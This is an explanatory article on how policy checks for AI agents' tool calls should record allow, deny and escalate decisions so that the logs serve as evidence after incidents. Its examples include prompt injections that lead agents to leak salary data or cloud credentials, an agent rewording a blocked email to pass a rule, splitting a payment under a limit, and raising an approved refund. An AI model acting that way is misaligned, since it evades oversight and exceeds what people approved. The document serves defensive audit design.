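# Logging AI agents' authorization decisions: what makes the records usable as evidence after an incident

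## Authorization decisions and the logs that record them

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model chooses actions and software carries them out. The model produces only text, so to act it writes a *tool call*, a structured request to run a named function with stated arguments, such as a charge of 500 US dollars to a particular card. The *harness*, the software that runs the agent, passes text to the model, extracts any tool calls from the reply and routes them to the programs that move money, send email or change a database. It then returns the result to the model as text, which may affect the model's next request.

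An organisation that does not want the model alone to decide which tool calls run can put a *policy check* between the model and its tools. The check compares each tool call with written rules and returns one of three decisions. *Allow* lets the call run, *deny* stops it, and *escalate* holds it until a person decides. The check can write a *decision record* for every decision, and these records make up the decision log. After an incident, such as an unwanted payment or a deleted table, investigators use the log to find out what the agent requested and what permitted it.

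Saltzer and Schroeder argued in 1975 that a system should check every access at the moment of use, a rule that security engineers call complete mediation. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, describes how agents make actions harder to trace to a person. In a conventional application, a logged change leads back to one signed-in user. With an agent, the person who made the request, the model that picked the action, the software that holds the credentials and the service that receives the request can all be different parties. Each step may carry a valid identity even though nothing connects the final action to the person who made the original request. In a 2026 industry survey cited in the review, only 28% of organisations could trace agent actions to a human sponsor across all their environments.

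### One request, step by step

*Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) describes the Open Agent Passport (OAP), an open specification for checking tool calls before they run. Uchibeke founded the company that develops and operates the reference implementation, so the paper's measurements are the vendor's own. In one of the paper's examples, an agent with a limit of $100 per transaction attempts to charge $500.

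1. The model writes a tool call naming the function `payments.charge`, with the amount 500 and the currency USD. No money has moved.
2. The harness reaches a *hook*, a point where it pauses and runs another program before going on. In OAP this hook has the name `before_tool_call`; the equivalent in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is `PreToolUse`. The harness sends the function name and arguments to the policy check and waits.
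3. The check reads the agent's credential, finds the $100 limit, and evaluates the rule "amount greater than the maximum per transaction". The rule's condition is true.
4. The check returns deny, together with a reason code (`oap.limit_exceeded`), a sentence that a person can read, an identifier for the decision and a signature.
5. The harness does not run the function. It can pass the reason to the model, which can then tell the user why the payment failed.
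6. The check writes the decision record to storage.

The last two steps can overlap. In Uchibeke's measurements, the caller waits a median of 53 milliseconds for a decision, including about 10 for signing. Writing to the log takes about 9 milliseconds more, after the decision is returned. This order hardly matters for a denial, but after an allow decision the payment could begin before its record is stored, and a crash in that interval could leave the payment with no log entry.

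Other safeguards would miss this $500 charge. A sandbox restricts the agent to certain files and network addresses, but the payment service is one of the allowed addresses. A second model that screens requests for malicious intent would classify the charge as an ordinary payment. Only a component that checks the amount against the $100 limit would block it.

### The authorization function

The general form of such a check is a function with three inputs and two outputs:

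authorize(call, credential, policy) → (decision, log entry)

Uchibeke writes authorization as authorize(T, P, Π) → (D, L). The call T carries the function name, arguments and context. The credential P, called the "passport", is a signed document that states the agent's identity, capabilities and limits, whether the passport is active, and an assurance level, meaning how thoroughly someone has verified the party behind the agent. The policy Π lists the arguments a call must supply and a set of rules, each pairing a condition with a reason for denial.

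The OAP algorithm applies its tests in a fixed order:

- If the passport is not active, deny.
- If the passport does not list the capability that the call needs, deny.
- If no policy exists for that capability, deny.
- If the assurance level is below the policy's minimum, deny.
- If the condition of any rule is true, deny with that rule's reason code.
- If the passport requires human approval, escalate.
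- Otherwise, allow.

Every one of these exits produces a signed log entry. The algorithm stops at the first test that fails, so a charge that is both too large and in an unsupported currency gets only one reason code, and the absence of a reason code for the currency doesn't show that the currency was acceptable. Escalation comes after the rules, so the $500 charge is rejected without anyone being asked to approve it. The reference implementation does not yet include the escalation step. Organisations that need human approval build it into their own application, and evidence of the approval may then sit outside the decision log.

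The algorithm also evaluates each call separately, so five consecutive $100 charges all pass the limit check and produce five correct allow entries, for a total of $500. Uchibeke acknowledges this gap and says that a draft of the next version keeps running totals.

The paper claims five properties for the function. It is deterministic, meaning the same inputs always give the same decision, because the rules contain only comparisons and membership tests and don't call a model. Every valid input gets a decision, which Uchibeke calls completeness. This is narrower than the completeness of a log, which means that every relevant event has an entry. An invalid passport or a missing policy leads to a deny. No call can run without an allow, and every decision produces a signed entry. Four of these properties follow from the algorithm's branches. The claim that no call can run without an allow depends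 on the harness actually invoking the hook, so Uchibeke states the result as conditional on trusting the harness.

Because the function is deterministic, an investigator who still has the call, the passport and the policy as they stood at the time can run it again and compare the result with the log. But the rerun tests the decision against the rule as written, which may not match what its author wanted. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, a page on the rule language in Amazon's agent platform, contains an example. The stated requirement is that refunds be "limited to $500 or less", but the rule permits a refund only if the amount is below $500. The rule would deny a request for exactly $500, and the log would accurately record a denial that the business did not intend.

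### Where the check sits

An authorization check can record only what reaches it. Surapani and colleagues identify six places where the check can run: beside the model, in the software that coordinates the agent's steps, in a wrapper around each tool, at a gateway in front of the tools, at the boundary of the sandbox or operating system, and inside the service that performs the action. A check near the model has the most context about the task but is the least able to stop a call that takes another route. The service is the best place to stop such a call, but a check there has the least context.

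Their worked example, which is hypothetical, illustrates the trade-off. A user asks a calendar assistant to summarise the week's meetings. One invitation contains a sentence asking for the user's salary information to be sent to an outside address. The model treats that sentence as an instruction and proposes a call to the personnel system, then an email to the outside address. The check denies both because the user's task covered only reading a calendar and the text that prompted the calls came from an untrusted source. The resulting record includes the rule that matched and the untrusted source.

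A check outside the coordinating software produces a less complete record. A wrapper around the email tool can detect the outside recipient but has no access to the invitation, so it cannot distinguish this message from one the user requested. A gateway at the mail service receives a valid credential and an outside recipient address. A check in the coordinating software, with access to the history of where each piece of text came from, is the only one that can give the full reason for the denial, but refusing a call that bypassed the harness requires a check at the mail service. Surapani and colleagues therefore recommend several layers of checks, which leave an investigator with several logs to reconcile.

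### Fail-closed and advisory operation

The harness must block denied actions for a log entry of a denied payment to be evidence that no money moved. An arrangement is *fail-closed* if no action can run without an allow decision, even when the policy check is down. It is *advisory* if the action can run whatever the check decides.

Amazon's agent platform, Bedrock AgentCore, can enforce authorization decisions or log them without enforcing them. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, the platform intercepts every action that passes through its gateway and evaluates it outside the agent's own code. AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* describes the two settings. In ENFORCE mode, the gateway follows the decision, allowing a request only if some policy permits it and no active policy forbids it. In LOG_ONLY mode, the platform computes and logs the same decision, but the gateway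 does not act on it.

Running a check this way lets an operator watch real traffic for days or weeks and see which legitimate requests a new rule would have blocked before switching enforcement on. Operators can also switch enforcement off again, for the whole engine or for a single policy, and a change takes a few seconds to reach live traffic. An investigator therefore can't tell whether a deny from this platform blocked the request without knowing which mode applied to the engine and to the policy at that moment.

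Claude Code has a different weakness, because its `PreToolUse` hooks are *fail-open* by default. When a hook returns deny, the harness blocks the call. But when a hook crashes, times out or never starts because someone mistyped its path, the call continues through the normal permission flow, according to Anthropic's documentation. Even an exit code of 1, the usual Unix code for failure, does not by itself stop the call. Operators who want a fail-closed hook must set the `onFailure` option to "block".

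Uchibeke lists the Claude Code hook among OAP's production integrations. An algorithm that denies calls when a policy is missing can therefore sit behind a harness that allows them when the algorithm fails to start. The program that writes the decision records is not running then either. OAP's specification lets operators choose to fail open during development or migration, but it requires the log to record that override, so later readers do not have to guess whether it was in effect.

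### Four records of one event

A single tool call can leave traces in four records, though people often refer to "the agent's logs" as if they were one set. The records have different writers, and each misses different information.

The *transcript* holds the model's input and output text. The harness saves it (Claude Code, for example, keeps a transcript file for each session and gives hooks its location), but the model writes much of the content. A transcript in which the model wrote "I have paid the invoice" is therefore good evidence that it wrote those words but poor evidence of a payment. In the *trace*, the harness records its own steps, including which hook ran, which function it dispatched, how long each took and what failed. The *decision log* comes from the policy check. The system where the effect occurs, such as the payment processor, mail server or database, keeps a fourth record.

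A decision log need not be a separate file. AWS, for example, reports the results of policy evaluation inside the trace. Whether an entry belongs to the decision log depends on which component produced it.

| Record | Who writes it | What a reader can learn from it | The $500 charge, fail-closed | The $500 charge, advisory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | The harness saves it; the model, the user and the tools supply the text | What the model read and what it requested | Request, then a message of denial | Request, then a message of success |
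| Trace | The harness | What the software did, in what order | Hook ran; function not dispatched | Hook ran; function dispatched |
| Decision log | The policy check | Which decision the rules gave, and why | Deny, limit exceeded | Deny, limit exceeded |
| Log of the affected system | The payment processor | What actually happened | No charge | Charge of $500 |

The decision log has the same entry in both cases. Unless the record also states the mode of operation, someone with only that log cannot tell whether $500 left the account. The processor's log shows whether it did, but not whether the request ever went through a policy check. If an outside company runs the payment system, the processor's log is also an *independent record*, one written by a party that the agent and its operators do not control. A database that the operator administers is not independent.

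### What the evidence has to establish

Designers of decision logs rely on two cryptographic tools. A *hash* is a short, fixed-length value computed from data, and any change to the data will almost certainly change the hash. A *digital signature* is a value that only the holder of a private key can feasibly produce for a given piece of data and that anyone with the matching public key can verify. OAP signs each decision record and links each agent's records in a chain of hashes.

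A valid signature proves that the holder of a particular key signed a particular entry. Surapani and colleagues treat proving that a person understood and intended the specific action as a separate, open problem. The person approves a task in ordinary language, and the model turns it into specific calls, but there is no cryptographic record of how it did so.

To serve as evidence after an incident, a log must let investigators determine what the check decided, on which call and under which rule. They must also be able to tell whether anyone has altered the entry since the check wrote it, a property security engineers call *integrity*. Hashes and signatures help detect such changes. Finally, investigators need to know whether any entries are missing. This property is *completeness*, and signatures on the surviving entries can't show that another entry was never written.

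An authentic entry in a complete log may still not show that the permission covered the action that took place. Suppose the log records an allow for a $90 charge, and the payment processor's log records a $90 charge a moment later. The money may have gone to a different recipient from the one the check approved, or the credential may have expired before the charge went through.

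## What each decision record should contain

Most software writes a log entry when something happens, such as a server sending a file or a database deleting a row. If an agent's log works this way, a refused payment leaves no entry, because there was no payment to log.

*Signed Decision Records for Agent Authorization* (B, 2026) proposes writing the log entry when the policy check reaches its decision. The log can then include decisions that no action followed, such as refusals, permissions that expired and permissions that nobody used. The proposal is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops Internet protocols. Such drafts lapse after six months unless their authors update them. B draws on experience with a fail-closed system and claims that refusals are the records people need most often and keep least often,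 but gives no figures.

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario that shows why logs should include more than completed actions. An agent queries customer records and drafts an email. A policy check blocks the email, the agent rewrites it, and a person approves the second version. A log of completed actions would contain only the query and the sent email. An auditor reading that log couldn't tell an ordinary approved email from one that the agent had reworded to get past a rule.

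Unused permissions raise a similar problem. Suppose a manager lets an agent pay a supplier up to $5,000 during one week, and the supplier complains that no money arrived. An action log would be empty whether the agent never tried to pay or tried only after the permission expired.

Recording every decision takes little storage. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), an Internet-Draft that proposes a standard log format for agents, estimates that 10,000 records a day take up 10 to 20 megabytes, or at most about 7 gigabytes a year.

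### An entry when each state begins

B extends the argument to any state that someone may later need to reason about, such as a request waiting for approval. Each state needs an entry when it begins. Suppose a policy check escalates a $2,000 payment at 14:00 to a manager who is on holiday. If the system writes an entry only when the manager answers, the log will look as if the agent never asked. If the system instead writes an entry at 14:00 naming the manager, the lack of a later entry amounts to a claim that the payment is still waiting, and investigators know which party made that claim.

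Under the rule, a single payment needs an entry when the request goes to a person, when the permission takes effect, when the payment starts, and when the permission ends. *Signed Authorization-Evidence Records for WIMSE-Authorized AI Agent Actions* (Munoz, 2026), an Internet-Draft from the vendor Keel API, similarly gives each permission a status that changes over time, with values such as "evaluated", "completed", "expired" and "revoked". In Sharif's format, every session begins with a start entry. If the agent crashes before writing a closing entry, monitoring software should add one and mark it as a failure.

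Nian and colleagues ran into the same problem when they defined a measure of how many phases of a run a log covers. Their measure can't distinguish a phase that never happened from one that wasn't logged. They suggest that logs may need markers at the start and end of each phase, and treat the measurement as an open problem.

B rejected having systems repeat the entry at intervals to show that a state persists. If the repeats stopped, a reader would not know whether the state had ended and its closing entry was missing, or the system had failed. B relies on a separate health check to tell which.

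Waiting states often have a deadline, and B recommends logging the rule that sets it as well as the time itself. For example, an operator might declare before the run that approval lapses after three times the expected duration, then record the expected duration for each case. An auditor can then check whether the rule was reasonable and whether the operator followed it. If the log gives only a time, such as 16:00, someone could have chosen it after the outcome was known. B also cites a measurement from an IETF mailing list in which too short a deadline cut off about three quarters of long-running work. In an audit log, such a deadline would make normal operation look like repeated violations.

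An entry at the start of a state doesn't show whether the agent is making progress, because an agent that began a task and got stuck leaves the same entry as one that is working. B says no mechanism in the draft can distinguish them. The rule also doesn't cover software that acts without asking for permission, since such software never enters any of the states.

### What each field is for

Nian and colleagues give a formal reason to choose the fields carefully. If checking a rule requires a field that is missing from every log entry that could bear on the rule, nobody can decide from the log whether the agent complied. Two histories that differ only in the missing field produce identical logs, so adding more entries of the same kind doesn't help. In their example, the log lists a database call but omits the query and the data it returned, so an auditor can't reconstruct the call.

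Each record should first identify the agent and the versions of its software and model. Without the versions, an investigator can't tell whether a change in behaviour followed an update. Sharif requires the software version in every record but makes the model identifier optional, so an operator could replace the model without a visible change in the log. A model name that always points to the provider's newest release causes the same problem.

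Investigators also need to know whose authority the agent was using. Many agents run under a shared service account, whose name doesn't identify a person. The record should say how the system established the identity, because a name supplied by the caller is weaker evidence than one from a verified login. In Munoz's reference implementation, the server can identify the calling agent from its credential and override a conflicting claim, and it sets a flag when it has done so. The implementation doesn't yet fill in the field for the person the agent acts for.

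When one agent passes work to another, the record needs the whole delegation chain. In another of Nian and colleagues' examples, agent A gives a task to agent B, which uses a third-party add-on to call an outside service. The log contains B's call but nothing about A, so an investigator can't find where the request began. In *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions*, a 2026 draft they have since revised, Kuehlewind and Birkholz write that existing audit mechanisms do not consistently represent delegation or user intent. Surapani and colleagues recommend recording the state of the chain at the time of the call as well as the credential that the last agent presented.

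Each record should include the tool's version and a hash of its schema, because the tool's name alone doesn't establish what a call meant. A tool's *schema* is the machine-readable description of its purpose and arguments, which the model reads before writing a call. If version 1 of a payment tool takes amounts in dollars and version 2 takes them in cents, a logged amount of "500" could mean $500 or $5. The hash makes it possible to detect a schema change even if the publisher didn't change the version number. It can't detect what Surapani and colleagues call implementation drift, in which the program behind the tool changes while its schema stays the same.

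Each decision record should contain the action's *effect-setting arguments*, which are the values that determine what the action does, such as the recipient, the amount or the file. Without them, a record might show that the agent asked to make a payment but omit the recipient and amount. The record should also contain the policy version and the rule that matched, so that investigators can tell whether the check applied a rule that was in force at the time.

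Policies also depend on other information, such as a spending limit, the status of a credential or the source of the text that prompted the call. *Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a developer who asks an agent to summarise issues on a software project. One issue contains hidden instructions, and the agent reads the developer's cloud credentials, sends them to an outside address and deletes the project's history. The logs contain only tool calls that look legitimate. If each record included the source of the text that prompted the call, an investigator could trace the calls to the malicious issue.

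Each decision needs a reason code. A "deny" without one could mean that the agent broke a rule, that its credential had expired, or that no policy existed for the tool, and each problem requires a different repair. Fixed codes also let an analyst count refusals by cause, which is difficult with free-text reasons.

The approval field names the person who approved the action, with the time and the request that the person saw. If nobody approved the action, the field should show whether the policy required approval. If it is blank either way, the reader can't tell a routine action from a violation. The reader has to check separately whether an approval covered the action taken, by comparing the arguments in the approved request with those the agent used.

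A *correlation identifier* is a value that every system handling the same request copies into its own log. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) presents a constructed case in which an agent's log entry for an email has no correlation identifier and names no *grant*, the permission that an authorization server issues. The server's log for that hour is lost. The firm's policy requires a grant for every such email, but the surviving records can't show whether this email had one.

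Recording separate times for the request and the decision lets an investigator place the record roughly in sequence. In Sharif's worked example, the agent calls the payment tool 10 milliseconds after deciding to approve a payment. The same draft requires an alert only when a clock drifts by more than 100 milliseconds, so if two machines had written those entries, an investigator could not prove from the timestamps which event came first. B also calls for the record to state whether the system signed it when it made the decision or later, when someone retrieved it. A signature added at retrieval shows only what the log contained at that point.

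The last field is the outcome, which the policy check can't know when it allows an action. Munoz handles this with two linked records, one for the permission and a "closure record" for the request the system sent. In Sharif's example, a single record covers the payment call, with a start time, an outcome of "success" and a duration of 890 milliseconds. Writing nothing until the payment finished would lengthen the time during which a crash could leave a payment unrecorded.

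### How existing lists compare

The oldest list here comes from control AU-3 in NIST Special Publication 800-53, the catalogue of security controls for US federal information systems. It requires an audit record to establish what type of event occurred, when and where it occurred, its source and outcome, and the identity of the people, subjects or objects involved. The control applies to any computer system and leaves organisations to decide on further fields.

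The AI Identity Management System (AIMS) is an Internet-Draft specific to agents. It began as *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and Rosomakho, 2026), which described how existing identity standards could apply to agents. In mid-August 2026, Surapani and colleagues still listed it as an individual submission that no working group had adopted. Zhao and colleagues cite a September version from the IETF's WIMSE working group, which deals with identity for software. Adoption gives the draft more standing, but it is still a work in progress, and Zhao and colleagues note that it creates no legal duty.

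In *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026), both affiliated with the company Accentrust, describe a system that turns the user's request into a short-lived "intent certificate" listing the kinds of action the request justifies. They define a trace as field-complete if it contains nine items: a hash of the request, the certificate, the policy derived from it, the tools visible to the model, the tool called, its arguments, the decision, the reason and the outcome. Their completeness score is the share of traces with all nine. It measures only whether the fields are present, so a trace full of wrong values could still count as field-complete.

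| Field | NIST AU-3 | AIMS minimum | Agent Audit Trail, Sharif | Field-complete trace, Zhu and Wang |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent identity | Yes, in general terms | Yes | Yes | In the certificate |
| Agent and model version | No | No | Agent required, model optional | No |
| Responsible person | Yes, in general terms | When present | Only a person who intervenes | In the certificate |
| Delegation chain | No | No | Separate delegation entries | No |
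| Tool and schema version | No | Tool only | Tool required, version optional | Tool; version planned |
| Effect-setting arguments | No | No | Hash only | Yes |
| Policy version and rule | No | No | Optional reference | Policy; version planned |
| Inputs the policy read | No | Risk or security state | Optional | Certificate and visible tools |
| Decision | As an outcome | Yes | As an outcome | Yes |
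| Reason for a refusal | No | No | No | Yes |
| Approval | No | No | Optional | No separate field |
| Correlation identifier | No | Yes | Record and session identifiers | In the certificate |
| Time | Yes | Yes | Yes | Certificate times only |
| Outcome of the action | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Zhao and colleagues criticise the AIMS minimum for requiring records to include the requested action but not the arguments that determine its effect. Munoz's draft supports this reading. It restates the seven items from the July 2026 version of AIMS, and the relevant one is "action requested and authorization decision", with no mention of a recipient or an amount. An implementer could interpret "action requested" to include the arguments, but a record containing only `payments.charge` and "deny" also meets the requirement. Zhao and colleagues point out that security guidance from OWASP, a non-profit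 organisation, does call for logging the arguments.

Sharif's format covers more of the fields than AIMS, but its standing is weaker because it is an individual draft whose first version expired on 29 September 2026. None of these lists contains every field, so an operator who adopts one will need to add to it.

### A refused payment, written out

The invented record below describes the $500 charge attempted by an agent with a limit of $100 per transaction. The gateway that evaluated the policy would also have forwarded the call if the policy had allowed it, so it could record the outcome as soon as it refused the charge. A signed log would add a signature and a link to the previous entry.

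```json
{
  "record_id": "dec-2207",
  "correlation_id": "pay-7f31",
  "session_id": "s-418",
  "agent": {
    "id": "payment-agent",
    "version": "3.2.0",
    "model": "example-model-2026-08-14"
  },
  "responsible_person": {
    "id": "user:okafor",
    "source": "verified_login"
  },
  "delegation_chain": [
    "user:okafor", "purchasing-agent", "payment-agent"
  ],
  "tool": {
    "name": "payments.charge",
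    "version": "2.4",
    "schema_sha256": "c81f...9a"
  },
  "arguments": {
    "amount": "500.00",
    "currency": "USD",
    "recipient": "supplier-0093",
    "card": "card-12"
  },
  "policy": {
    "id": "payments",
    "version": "17",
    "rule": "amount > max_per_transaction"
  },
  "policy_inputs": {
    "max_per_transaction": "100.00",
    "credential_status": "active",
    "request_source": "user_message"
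  },
  "decision": "deny",
  "reason_code": "oap.limit_exceeded",
  "approval": {"status": "not_requested"},
  "enforcement": "fail_closed",
  "requested_at": "2026-09-14T14:07:31.120Z",
  "decided_at": "2026-09-14T14:07:31.173Z",
  "outcome": "blocked"
}
```

Suppose first that the record lacks `arguments`. An investigator can still infer from the rule and the limit that the amount was above 100, but can't tell which supplier the refused request named. Suppose the log also shows five allowed charges of $100 each to `supplier-0093` over the next minute. If the refused request named the same supplier, the agent may have split the payment into pieces that each passed the check; otherwise, the charges are probably unrelated to the refusal.

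A record that includes the arguments but omits `policy_inputs` can mislead an investigator. Suppose that at 14:07 the check reads a limit of $100 and refuses a $500 payment. The user complains, and an administrator raises the agent's limit to $1,000 that afternoon. A week later, an investigator looks up the limit, finds $1,000 and wrongly concludes that the check should have allowed the payment. `policy_inputs` would have shown the $100 limit that the check read. The policy version would not help, because the limit is part of the agent's credential and the text of the rule never changed.

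The third deletion is `correlation_id`. Suppose the payment processor's log contains a $500 charge to the same supplier nine seconds after the refusal. If the decision record and the charge both had the identifier `pay-7f31`, an investigator would know that the refused request had somehow gone through. A different identifier on the charge would point to a separate request, perhaps from a person using the same card. Without the identifier in the decision record, the investigator has only the amount, supplier and time, which fit both explanations.

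Losing some fields does much less harm. The reason code in this record mostly repeats the rule, so an investigator could do without it, though it would help an analyst count refusals across many policies.

### Raw values and hashes

The record above contains the amount and recipient in readable form, which Sharif's draft forbids. Under the draft, each tool call gets a SHA-256 hash of its parameters, and an operator who wants the originals for debugging must keep them in a separate system with access controls. In the draft's worked example, a £500 transfer, the six records contain no readable recipient, and the amount appears only because it is also in an optional field for the action's estimated cost.

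An investigator who has only the hash can test whether a suspected set of parameters matches it but can't read the parameters from it. To compare a hashed amount with a $100 limit, the investigator must first find the amount. The strings "500" and "500.00" have unrelated hashes, so everyone must write values in the same form before hashing them. Sharif specifies an exact form for hashing whole records but defines the parameter hash only as covering "the serialized parameters".

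A hash also conceals much less than it seems to when the value is easy to guess. There are only a million amounts between $0.01 and $10,000.00, so anyone who obtains the hash of an amount can hash them all on a laptop in about a second and look for the match. Hashing the amount together with the recipient makes the search longer, but 2,000 known suppliers give only two billion combinations, which a graphics card can hash in a few seconds. Sharif's example accidentally shows this weakness. Its hash of the payment parameters begins `d4735e3a265e16ee`, as does the SHA-256 hash of the single character "2". The value is evidently a placeholder, but anyone with a table of common hashes can recover it.

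The usual remedy is a *salt*, a long random value that the system adds before hashing and stores elsewhere. Without the salt, an attacker can't test guesses, but an auditor can't either, so losing it makes the hash useless as evidence. Salting also makes logs harder to compare. In Zhao and colleagues' sample records, the agent's log contains the hash of an email attachment, and the mail gateway computes its own hash of the file it delivers. These hashes match only because both systems hash the same bytes. If the agent's software added a salt, the gateway would need the same salt to produce a matching hash.

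Those sample records keep the recipient's address readable and hash only the attachment, which is sensible in most cases. Short values such as amounts and recipients decide whether an action was permitted, and hashing them hides little because they can be guessed. A long document is hard to guess, and an auditor usually needs only to confirm that it is the same document. Readable names and account numbers do create duties under privacy law, so an operator may restrict access to them or store them separately.

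### The model's stated reasons

Many models write out their reasoning before they make a tool call, and an operator could copy that text into the decision record. Like the rest of the transcript, it is evidence of what the model wrote, but only weak evidence of why the call happened. The calendar assistant that tried to email the user's salary information might well have written that the user had asked for the email, even though the user had not. An investigator could still use that statement as a lead and look for the text that the model had mistaken for a user's request.

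The model's explanation should not influence the policy check. If the check accepted it as a reason to allow a payment, anyone who could manipulate the model could manipulate the decision. Zhu and Wang avoid this by deriving the certificate only from the user's authenticated message and trusted details about the request. Documents, tool results and the model's earlier replies can't add permissions.

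Sharif's draft makes it easy to confuse an agent's own choice with the result of a policy check. Its "decision" entry records a choice the agent made. The example contains the value "approve", a confidence of 0.97, a count of two alternatives considered and a reference to a payment policy, but nothing shows that a separate component evaluated the policy. The draft also does not specify how the agent should calculate its confidence, so 0.97 has no clear meaning as evidence.

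Leaving the model's reasoning in the transcript is safer, with a link to it in the decision record and a hash that would expose later changes to the text. If an operator wants the reasoning in the record itself, it belongs in its own field, named something such as `model_statement`, separate from the policy's reason code. In the $500 example, the comparison that blocked the charge produced `oap.limit_exceeded`. The model's explanation to the user came afterwards and had no effect on the decision.

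## Showing that permission came before the action and covered it

Suppose an online shop's support agent refunds $180 to a customer. The shop's authorization server recorded a manager's approval of the refund, and the payment processor recorded the refund itself. Both records contain the same order, card and amount, but they would also match if the agent had made the refund before the manager approved it.

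B distinguishes *correspondence*, where two records agree about what happened, from *precedence*, where the order of a decision and its effect is established. Comparing hashes establishes only correspondence, because the refund details have the same hash whether the decision or the refund came first. *Security Principal and Verifier Binding for Agent Communication Protocols* (Bu, 2026), another individual Internet-Draft, adds that a shared hash can tie two records to one action but does not prove that anyone had authority for it. B's draft has little formal standing, but the distinction doesn't depend on anyone adopting it. The draft comes from a single company, and a patent disclosure covers some of its material, though on royalty-free terms.

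Timestamps may not show which event came first either. Suppose the authorization server recorded the approval at 14:07:31.0 and the processor recorded the refund at 14:07:32.2. The server's clock is accurate, but the processor's may be up to two seconds fast or slow. The refund therefore happened between 14:07:30.2 and 14:07:34.2, so it could have come before the approval. If the processor had recorded 14:07:36.0, the refund would have come after the approval even with the largest clock error, but an investigator would still have to trust that both systems recorded the times their clocks showed.

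### The four disclosures

B requires each decision record, or the declaration that governs it, to disclose four things. Without these disclosures, a reader can easily think the record proves more than it does.

- What the signature binds: the decision itself, or only the log's contents at a later retrieval. A hash chain can't make up for a late signature, because it orders only the entries inside it, and the refund is in another company's log.
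- What establishes the order, and who controls that mechanism. The authorization server never observes the refund, so its own timestamp shows at most when it signed the approval.
- Whether the component that decides also enforces. If the arrangement is only advisory, the refund could come before the decision.
- What any deadline derives from, so that an auditor can check the rule as well as the time.

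If nothing establishes whether the permission or the action came first, B requires the record to carry the label "correspondence-only". B argues that without such a label, implementers must either overclaim or report nothing, and that deployed systems overclaim. The draft gives no figures for this.

### Making the action depend on the decision

B describes two ways to prove that permission came before an action. In the *causal route*, the action can't happen without something the decision created. When the manager approves the refund, the authorization server generates a long random value and puts it in a signed grant. The processor refuses any refund without a valid value and copies the value into its own record. Nobody could have guessed the value before the server generated it, so the refund must have come after the approval. An investigator can confirm this from the two records, even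 if the processor's clock was wrong.

The proof depends on the server generating the value only when the manager approves. An attacker who controlled the server could issue values without approval, and B lists the server among the likely targets.

The proof also fails if the agent can present the same value twice, because it can then make two $180 refunds that each appear to follow properly from the one approval. A check for earlier use can miss this if two gateways keep separate lists, since both can accept the value at the same moment. *KedgeFlow* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a gateway that must first mark the permission as used in a shared database, in a step that only one request can complete. In the paper's test, 6,560 concurrent attempts to claim 82 permissions produced exactly one success for each permission.

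The gateway marks the permission as used before it sends the request. If the response gets lost, the outcome is recorded as unknown and the permission stays used, so the agent can't simply retry and risk a second refund. The system's developers, He and Yu, tested it on one machine with a mock target. Their results support the single-use claim but don't show that a real payment service would make exactly one refund.

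A value can also become stale. Suppose the manager approves the refund on Monday and the agent uses the value on Friday, after the customer has accepted a replacement instead. The approval came first, but it no longer reflects what the manager would want. B therefore requires the value to expire after a period set by a stated rule. If the rule were three times the expected duration and refunds normally took 20 seconds, this value would expire at 14:08:31. Enforcing the limit depends on clocks again, but a two-second clock error matters only for refunds within two seconds of the deadline.

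Circumstances can also change before the deadline. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, EffectMatch, that ties each approval to the state of the business records when it was given. In the paper's example, an application approves marking invoice 4711 as paid, and then someone blocks the vendor. The invoice and the requested change are the same, but the change in the vendor's status voids the approval.

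### Anchoring both times

The *temporal route* relies on outside evidence of when each record existed. Each party *anchors* its record by sending a hash of it to an independent timestamping service. If the service receives the hash of the approval at 14:07:31.4, the approval must have existed by then.

That does not help much if the time of the refund still comes from the processor's own clock. The refund could have happened as early as 14:07:30.2, more than a second before the anchor. Even if that clock were perfect, nobody else could check the time the processor reported.

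Suppose the processor also anchors its record, and the same service receives the hash at 14:07:32.5. Both times come from one clock, but an anchor proves only that a record existed by the time it was anchored. A processor that made the refund at 14:07:30.5 and waited two seconds to anchor the record would leave the same evidence. Comparing the two times can therefore show that permission came first only if the processor anchors its record as part of making the refund, and B acknowledges that no record format can guarantee this.

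The causal route is usually better because it establishes the order without relying on anyone's clock, but it requires the processor to check the value. If an outside processor won't, the shop can give the only refund credentials to a gateway that checks it, as in He and Yu's design. The processor's record then lacks the value, and the proof of order depends on trusting the gateway.

### What the approval covered

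A manager may approve an action by clicking a button in the agent's own interface. The agent's software then writes the only record of the approval, which may contain no more than an account name and the word "approved". Zhao and colleagues report that under the AIMS draft, such a click counts as authorization only if it is tied to a grant that the authorization server issued. Their external-email case depends on whether the approval was tied to such a grant.

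Suppose the manager clicks "approve" on the $180 refund, and the agent then raises it to $210 to include shipping. The contents of the approval record determine whether anyone can detect the change. The table also covers two other ways the refund could differ from what the manager approved.

| Approval record | Amount changed to $210 | Refund sent to another card | $180 refund made twice |
|---|---|---|---|
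| Click logged as "approved" | No visible conflict | No visible conflict | No visible conflict |
| Grant for $180 to this card | Conflict | Conflict | No visible conflict |
| Single-use grant for $180 to this card | Conflict | Conflict | Conflict |

If a fail-closed gateway checks the grant, it refuses the $210 refund, and the agent has to ask the manager again. The second approval gets its own grant, random value and time. If nothing checks the grant before the refund, an investigator can still find the mismatch by comparing the approved amount with the refunded amount.

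A grant can also allow a range of values. One for "up to $200" would permit a change to $195 but not to $210. In Zhu and Wang's system, a user's request to create an entry for 23.50 produces a certificate with a limit just above that amount, so a call for 2350, with the decimal point missing, fails. For an email attachment, the grant can contain a hash of the approved file.

Bu requires every security-relevant element of the action to fall within the grant, so the grant doesn't cover a refund to the right card for the wrong amount. An investigator also has to check whether the grant was still in force when the agent acted. A valid signature and an unexpired date don't show that nobody had revoked the grant, so the gateway should record any revocation check it made.

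If the approval record omits a value, other entries by the agent can't show that the person approved it. Suppose the authorization server recorded that the manager approved a refund to this card but left out the amount. The agent's log lists $180, but it could list $180 even if the manager had approved only $100. Zhao and colleagues prove the general result that if a policy requires a person to approve a value, and only the audited party's records contain that value, no sound method can conclude from the records that the person approved it.

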